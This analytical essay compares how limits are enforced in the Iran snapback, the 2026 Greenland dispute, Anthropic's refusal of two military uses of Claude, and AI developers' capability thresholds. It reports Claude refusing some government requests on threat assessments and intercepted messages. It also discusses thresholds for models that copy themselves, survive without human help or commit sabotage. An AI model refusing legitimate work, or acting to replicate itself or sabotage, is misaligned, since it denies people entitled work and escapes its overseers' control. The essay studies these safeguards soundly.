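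Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to invoke the clause, more than six years after Iran's first breach and seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They could use it only once, and using it would probably destroy what remained of the agreement. The threat of renewed sanctions had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, which Israel and the United States had interrupted by bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June. But the Europeans did not think Iran had done enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and so did a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six months. The sanctions returned on 27 September, and Iran later abandoned the inspection agreement.

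The clause had worked as its drafters intended up to that point, but Russia, China and Iran then denied that it had worked at all. Tabnak's *دست رد چین بر تحریمهای آمریکا علیه ایران* reported a Chinese diplomat's argument that the Europeans had not kept their own commitments or gone through all the agreement's dispute procedures. Iran maintains that the resolution behind the agreement expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. It repeated this position in December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

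The sanctions had come back without a vote, but the Security Council had to vote on how to supervise them. Snapback had authorised a panel of experts to report on violations, but Council members never approved the experts the UN Secretary-General proposed. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported. Washington now wants to set up a separate panel with other countries, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a panel could publish its findings, but it could not make China enforce sanctions that China considers void.

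### Why some reread the limit and others left

France and Germany did not need to leave the pact, because they could persuade their fellow members to change what it required. Leaving would also have been very hard, since the limits are in the EU's treaties and both countries depend on the euro. The United States, by contrast, could not credibly claim that Iran had exceeded 3.67 per cent when inspectors kept reporting otherwise, and it lost little by leaving the nuclear deal. This suggests that drafters who make a limit harder to reinterpret also need to give states more to lose by leaving.

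Reversing the voting rule helped in both cases, because a deadlock then favoured enforcement. But the Commission could still decline to propose a fine, and the Europeans could still put off snapback for years. Even after snapback, each state had to carry out the sanctions itself, and one that disagreed could go on trading.

Measurement worked better, at least while the bound party allowed it. The IAEA confirmed Iran's breach of the stockpile limit on the day it happened. Eurostat has corrected the figures of governments that disguised their deficits. Both bodies have permanent staff who can report a number without first deciding what anyone should do about it. Once the number is published, others can act on it, including opposition parties and investors. A government that depends on lenders has to worry about how they judge its deficit, whatever the Council decides.

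Iran has a stronger reason than any European treasury to keep inspectors out. Inspectors worked there almost daily before the strikes of June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that by November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Together, these amounts are about 45 times what the agreement allowed. Iran had also not let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

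Military attacks twice followed IAEA findings, in 2025 and in the war that began in February 2026, and Iran accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' authority as cover. The findings may not have caused either attack, but a state that expects its enemies to bomb the sites inspectors describe has good reason to stop giving inspectors access. Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it with attack.

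## Two lines drawn against the United States government in 2026

The United States lost little by leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, because no other party could do it much harm in return. In early 2026 two far weaker parties drew lines against the American government. Denmark and Greenland refused to hand over Greenland, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the military use them for two purposes. In both disputes the United States was the party to be bound, and its opponents had to find something it would mind losing.

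### The Greenland crisis

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. After returning to office in 2025, President Trump said repeatedly that the United States needed to control it for national security, and he would not rule out force. The Danish and Greenlandic governments replied that the island was not for sale. In early January 2026, American forces captured the president of Venezuela, which made the threat of force harder to dismiss.

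On 14 January Trump wrote that anything less than American control of Greenland was "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *Denmark and Greenland agree to form working group* (2026). The foreign ministers of Denmark and Greenland met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington that day, but they did not settle the dispute. Vivian Motzfeldt, the Greenlandic minister, said, "We have shown where our limits are."

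Denmark announced on the same day that it and some of its NATO allies would send more aircraft, ships and soldiers to Greenland. The Cyprus Mail reported that France was sending about 15 soldiers, Germany 13, Sweden three, Norway and Finland two each, and Britain and the Netherlands one each. These 37 or so joined about 150 Danish military and civilian personnel. The United States already had about 200 troops on the island.

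None of the governments officially called the deployment a tripwire. *European military mission in Greenland as US aim 'remains intact'* (Deshayes, 2026) reported that the Danish defence ministry described it as part of an exercise, while the German ministry spoke of Russian and Chinese threats in the Arctic. Danish officers also said the soldiers had come to prepare for exercises. Marc Jacobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College thought they were meant to show Washington that Denmark's allies would help defend Greenland and that they took American complaints about its security seriously. The official purpose let allies send soldiers without accusing the United States of planning an attack, but it left unclear what they would do if one came.

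Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said on 15 January that she did not think the troops would affect the president's decisions or his goal of acquiring Greenland. Two days later Trump threatened to impose tariffs from 1 February on Denmark and the seven European allies that had sent soldiers, unless they accepted an American takeover. The deployment had evidently influenced his choice of targets but had not changed his goal.

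On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said he would not use force. After meeting Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, he withdrew the tariff threat and announced a "framework" for a deal, as AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026) reported. The Danish government said the next day that Rutte could not negotiate on its behalf.

### What the agreement gave each side

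American negotiators at first wanted to remove every limit on the US military presence in Greenland, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). Trump told an interviewer that the deal would give the United States "total access" with no time limit.

The talks took eight months. In March, news reports said that Denmark had prepared to destroy runways in Greenland in case American forces tried to land. In July, the American government linked the dispute to its troops in Europe, on whom many NATO members rely for protection against Russia. Meanwhile, Denmark collected declarations of support. Canada signed a defence memorandum with Denmark, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in February, and the European Union signed a joint declaration with Denmark and Greenland in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, on 7 September.

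Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement in New York on 22 September. Greenland's parliament approved it in November without opposition, and Denmark's parliament ratified it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. Head Topics' *Denmark's Parliament Votes 109-0 to Ratify Arctic Security Deal* (2026) lists the main terms. The United States may expand its base at Pituffik in the north-west and set up defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east. It may also use Greenland for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system. Only NATO members may establish military installations on the island, and the agreement would still apply if Greenland became independent. The parties must coordinate any decision on further defence areas, according to Fakti's *Denmark ratifies agreement with the US on Greenland* (2026).

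Greenland remains part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, stressed that the agreement respects Danish sovereignty and the right of Greenlanders to decide their own future. Kenneth Howery, the American ambassador, called the agreement a tremendous accomplishment that would strengthen the security of both countries and of NATO. Trump accepted less than the control he had called indispensable in January, but he gained new bases.

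He could probably have got much of this without threatening anybody. A 2004 amendment to the 1951 defence agreement between the United States and Denmark, available from GovInfo, named Thule (now Pituffik) as the only American defence area but allowed for new ones under the 1951 terms. The United States could also send more troops if it informed Denmark and Greenland in advance, according to AFP's *US, Denmark to renegotiate 1951 Greenland defence pact* (2026). The limit on other countries' bases, which would also bind an independent Greenland, may be the more novel concession.

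The agreement did not need a vote in the American Senate, so a president may find it as easy to leave as the Iran deal. But by leaving, the United States would give up its legal claim to the new defence areas, which gives it some reason to keep to the agreement. Denmark could also withhold other access. In 2025 its parliament voted to allow American bases in Denmark itself, and the foreign minister said Denmark could end that arrangement if the United States tried to annex any of Greenland, according to The Irish Times' *Denmark greenlights US military bases on Danish soil* (2025).

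### Why the United States stepped back

Trump threatened the tariffs, withdrew them and renounced force within five days. Soldiers, lawmakers, trade officials and investors had all given him reasons to back down. Their effects are therefore hard to separate, though the order of events helps a little.

The allied soldiers arrived before the tariff threat and seem to have provoked it, so their arrival does not explain why Trump dropped it. They might have made him less willing to use force, since an American landing party would have had to capture or kill soldiers from several allied countries as well as Danes. But Europe could not easily have retaken the island, and small garrisons without the backing of a force that could retake the territory failed in Goa and Cyprus. Leavitt's denial is weak evidence, since the government would be unlikely to admit that 37 soldiers had changed its plans.

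Denmark's own preparations could have mattered more. A standing Danish order from 1952, much like Norway's, told soldiers to resist an attack without waiting for instructions. Destroying the runways would also have made it harder to seize the island before anyone could react. But a preparation deters only those who know about it. The reports about the runways appeared two months after Trump renounced force, so the preparations to destroy them cannot have influenced him in January unless American intelligence had found out earlier.

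Economic pressure fits the dates better. The EU had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and had suspended them only until early February. On 20 January the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by about 2 per cent. Trump withdrew his tariff threat the next day, and in his speech at Davos he complained that the dispute had hurt the stock market. Economic pressure explains well why he dropped the tariffs, but it explains less completely why he renounced force, since he could have kept that threat with no immediate downside.

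Congress does not seem to have restrained Trump immediately. A delegation of 11 lawmakers from both parties arrived in Copenhagen on 16 January, and he announced the tariffs the next day. But he would eventually have needed Congress to fund a purchase or an occupation, and some Republicans openly opposed taking Greenland by force.

It is also possible that Trump never meant to invade, though no public record settles what he intended. After the Washington meeting he refused to rule anything out but added, "I think something will work out." The threat of force may have been his opening bid in a negotiation about bases. But he had asked for ownership, not bases, and after the same meeting Frederiksen thought the United States still wanted to take over Greenland.

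The United States had little military need to take Greenland, because it could already station troops there. Ownership would mainly have brought minerals, prestige and freedom from having to consult anyone. An invasion could have destroyed NATO, as Frederiksen had warned, and the United States had so little to gain that even a small risk of this may have deterred it. Greenland is therefore decent evidence that a weak party can hold a line against a strong one that can get most of what it wants without crossing it. It is much weaker evidence about cases where the strong party can get what it wants only by crossing the line.

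### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

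That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Officials may lawfully hold far more records about citizens than they could read, but an AI system could read them all.

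Anthropic could not have caught the Pentagon crossing either line without an insider's report, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* noted that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. On the Pentagon's account, then, the dispute was about whether a company could forbid such uses.

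### The argument against a supplier's veto

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that a supplier should not set military policy. On this view, voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws and courts interpret them, but nobody elected Anthropic. A company that bans by contract a use of AI that Congress has not banned is therefore replacing the judgement of elected officials with its own. Hegseth reportedly compared this to a manufacturer telling the military it could not use an aircraft for a particular mission.

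There is also a practical argument that a commander has to know a system will work before relying on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later developed a version for national security work but kept its two contractual restrictions.

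The argument also applies whether or not these restrictions are wise. If one supplier may write such rules, others may too, and the armed forces could end up with a different list of forbidden missions for every piece of software. A company that people trust today may have different owners or opinions in ten years. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object to a supplier that refused to let its products be used to defend an ally.

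These are strong reasons for the Pentagon not to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, and Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own vendors. They are weaker reasons to think that "all lawful uses" protects the public. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, argues that no statute addresses autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. If so, "lawful" permits almost anything. Hegseth's supporters can reply that Congress should fill the gap, and the column agrees that Congress needs to act. Until it does, the choice is between limits set by a private company and limits the Pentagon sets for itself.

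The argument also gives the government no obvious reason to punish a company for declining to sell on its terms.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

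Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract with the message, "I think we are very close here."

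Platformer reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to the standard of all lawful use. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. That agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", so the three companies may not have accepted identical terms, though Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures stood. Lin issued an injunction on 26 March, which limited the damage.

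### Two courts and two statutes

Two lawyers writing for the website Lawfare predicted on 2 March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about only one of the two statutes Hegseth had relied on.

One of them defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed to Michael's friendly email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and also cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model that several agencies wanted for cybersecurity.

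The other statute covers anyone who might deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation, and it does not require malice. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under this law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought this irrelevant. The law applied, in his view, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might add more that would stop the military from using it for authorised work. The court also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms.

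The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. Lin found that Anthropic could not change a model the Pentagon had already installed, while Katsas was concerned about how the company might design the next one. But Lin also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should catch many such restrictions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". If the majority's reading stands, any supplier that openly builds limits into its product risks exclusion for doing so.

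By late 2026 the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling did not bar other agencies from buying Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Journalists expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

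### Leverage and allies

Unlike Greenland, Claude could be replaced. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Once its rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic was in much the same position as a lone merchant boycotting a medieval city. Its leverage was greatest in the short run, because in February Claude was the only leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. This may explain why Hegseth wanted six more months of service from Anthropic right after calling it a security risk.

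With Mythos, Anthropic had something new it could withhold, but it does not seem to have tried. The company gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Amodei had also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Those offers made it easier for the Pentagon to leave and for Anthropic to say that it was not coercing the military.

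Denmark's allies had more to lose by joining in, but seven governments sent soldiers anyway and then faced tariffs for it. EU members set their tariffs jointly, so Trump could not easily have split off Germany by offering it a separate trade deal, as Bruges tried to split off Cologne. The whole bloc would have retaliated, including countries that had sent no soldiers.

The court docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed on the government's side. But a brief does not deprive the Pentagon of anything, and the companies that could have refused it the same two uses could gain a contract by agreeing. If they had all refused, the Pentagon would have had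 to accept the restrictions, do without the leading American models, or try to compel the companies to supply them.

The two lines also differed in how easily anyone could see a crossing. Everybody would have noticed if American troops had taken over Nuuk. Surveillance can expand in secret, and people may disagree about how many Americans the government must watch before it counts as mass surveillance. Even if every supplier had insisted on the same clause, they would still have needed a way to check whether the Pentagon was honouring it.

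Denmark kept Greenland, but it endured months of threats and had to accept wider American military rights. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and faced a long legal fight for keeping its two restrictions. Its refusal limits only what Anthropic will sell, so the Pentagon can still pursue either restricted use with another company's model if that company's terms allow it.

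## Capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to limit what a customer could do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set limits on themselves, promising to add safeguards or stop work once their models reach a named level of ability. The developer is bound by this promise but also does most of the enforcing, since it sets the threshold, tests its own models against it and decides what to do about the results.

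### Karnofsky's design

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment sets out how such a promise should work. The developer first chooses a tripwire capability. His main example is the ability to give a malicious person with a college education, but no special expertise, a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent. If a model has this capability, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, the developer would need a safety margin, pausing earlier, when tests showed that the tripwire was near.

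Testing for the capability directly would mean asking amateurs to build the weapon. Karnofsky suggests giving them a harmless task of similar difficulty, but even that takes time and many people. If a model gave each participant a 10 per cent chance of success, a trial with 20 people would still produce no successes about 12 per cent of the time. Developers would need to see 29 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 10 per cent.

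Developers therefore mostly use quicker tests, such as questions about biology, which are much easier than the task the tripwire describes. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire. Once a model passes, developers need to know whether it is close, and these tests can't show that.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed a backstop called limit evals, the hardest tests a developer could run in practice. If a model could guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon in question, the developer should assume the model might well have the tripwire capability, and act on that assumption. He also thought the companies' own thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. One of OpenAI's depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance", and people could disagree about how much improvement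 was meaningful.

He wanted to reserve tripwires for threats that could do enormous damage and developers could not prevent quickly or cheaply. His rough standard was a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in his design. He wrote that nobody can completely rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, and that careful developers may keep their promises while careless ones rush ahead. He also thought nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. He regarded the early policies as prototypes for regulation.

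### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. The company placed its current models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks meant to reveal an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

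Anthropic's policy set a numerical safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began, and it promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model that only just avoided the trigger could therefore reach at most two thirds of the dangerous level before the next test. With tests only after every eightfold increase, it could have exceeded that level by a third.

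If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or once it had decided that the test was too cautious, written a new one and updated the policy. The second route left room for reinterpretation, although the board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

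Anthropic's 2023 policy made very little allowance for competition. A footnote said that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. An emergency clause allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially, but the example it gave was a rogue state whose reckless AI programme was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

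### The first threshold Anthropic reached

The numerical margin lasted about a year. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways in which it had fallen short by October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin because it had no technique that could predict the margin with confidence. Both lapses were minor and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it dealt with them by relaxing the rule. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three. It also turned the threshold for self-copying into a checkpoint that called for more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability justified ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first named.

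On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the standard to one it could meet. Its stated reason, which may also be true, was that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users finding a way around its safeguards.

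Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, although it had not established that it had. This is how a safety margin is supposed to work. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In a post about the next version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 requirement led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers.

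This is the clearest case of a threshold changing what Anthropic did, though most of the evidence comes from the company. Even without a policy, Anthropic would have wanted some protection against its product helping a terrorist. But it had described the safeguards in 2023, before any of its models needed them, so activating them in 2025 was not just an improvised response to bad publicity. The restraint was also fairly mild. Anthropic says it met the standard at reasonable cost, and it released the model. The policy had made Anthropic build safeguards but had not visibly made it hold back a model.

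### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

The next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, was harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached it. Anthropic added that this ability was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

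Two weeks later, on the day Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum about military use, a completely rewritten policy took effect. Version 3.0 has no threshold for automating entry-level research. Its research threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams, and a separate entry covers the risk that widely used AI systems might commit sabotage. The new version also drops the general duty to pause. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

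Anthropic gave three main reasons. Capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Schelling saw the same difficulty in drawing a line where harm builds up gradually.

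The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and the American debate had shifted towards competition and growth. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report had found that nobody could currently achieve the security needed to keep the most capable states from stealing a model.

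Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It rejected this reinterpretation and openly withdrew from part of its commitment instead.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues, more generally, that what matters to the world is the total risk from all developers. It adds that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

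The case against pausing alone depends on how much rivals would gain from the pause. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 unit of risk a year and each of two careless rivals adds 3, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses, its unit disappears, but its customers and staff might move to the rivals and help them go faster. If each rival then added 3.6, the total would rise to 7.2. If each added only 3.2, the total would fall to 6.4 and the pause would have helped. Nobody has measured how much rivals would gain, and a developer has a commercial interest in overestimating it. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

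The example also leaves out companies' imitation of each other. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If one company's strict promise leads others to strengthen their commitments, a weaker promise may let them weaken those commitments again, though that effect is just as hard to measure.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

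Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and they have a good case based on the 2023 text. The company had said it would pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It had also considered whether dangerous models made by others would excuse it from pausing, and had decided they would not. By 2026, competition from less careful developers was one of its main reasons for withdrawing the promise.

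In Anthropic's favour, its first policy, from 2023, said that it would change over time and set out a procedure for doing so. The company announced the new version and explained it at length. It also made the change before reaching the higher levels, so it was not excusing an earlier failure to pause. But the first policy had led readers to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level or a modified test, and removing the central duty was not incremental.

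Anthropic can draw a further defence from Karnofsky's papers. He wrote in 2024 that an early policy might contain an escape clause about less careful rivals, and that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low. He argued that companies should experiment with such policies and revise them, even if many of the details later look mistaken. He has since joined Anthropic, but he wrote this before the company needed the defence. Still, his argument justifies only a promise that has an escape clause or is openly called provisional, and the 2023 policy used firmer language about pausing than that.

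Nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to the original wording. Customers had no contractual right to a pause, and the board only had to consult the Trust before approving a change. Critics could damage Anthropic's reputation, which matters to a company that presents itself as unusually careful, but that risk did not stop the change. The policy could still influence everyday decisions, since staff had to work under whatever version was in force, but it was a much weaker restraint on leaders who had come to think the duty to pause was a mistake.

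### What the new policy still requires

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what remains of the duty to delay. It applies to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, those that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were six months ahead and its safeguards needed nine months of work, it could go ahead with about three months of the work undone, or more if it decided sooner that its lead was no longer significant.

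Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, has contained the risk. It must then match their safeguards. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, and it would be no harder for Anthropic to use, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that people concerned about safety fear most. Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are being cautious. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell, and in those cases it may go ahead. The April 2026 revision added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances, but it would have that freedom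 without a policy.

In place of the general duty, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards, and says it will publicly grade its progress towards them. In April it announced that it had completed two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The company chooses the goals and judges its own progress, but it would have to explain a failure in public.

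Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Outsiders would notice a missing report, much like a cancelled election in Fearon's argument. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make its own contribution to risk smaller. Outside review is required if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. In February Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trials of one.

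### A threshold that keeps moving

The definition of "highly capable" therefore determines when Anthropic might have to delay, and helps determine when outsiders must see the full evidence. The company has revised it twice since February. The first definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress itself, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress.

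Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost of employing them. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, and AI doing the research is at least a plausible cause. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times more effective.

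The pace of progress must be double both the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. Suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of nine a year to a factor of three because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI systems doing the research kept it at nine. They would have doubled the pace people could have achieved alone, but the threshold would not be met because progress had not accelerated overall.

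Anthropic argues that in this case progress would probably continue at the same rate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the threshold narrower than one natural reading of the February text, and the company made the change while its models were taking over more of its research. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons also became narrower. In February it covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team, but since May it has covered models that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

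A developer should improve its threshold definitions as it learns more about a danger, but it could also change them to avoid a constraint, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing every version of its policy with a list of changes. Some changes have strengthened oversight. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. But in July it cut the group of employees who must see the complete Risk Report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200, citing the company's growth and the need to protect sensitive information.

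### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company promised not to release any model that still rated above medium after safeguards, and to stop developing any that still rated critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps two capability levels, High and Critical, and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out entire operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

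OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. This is one of the firmest rules in any developer's policy, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and meeting it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

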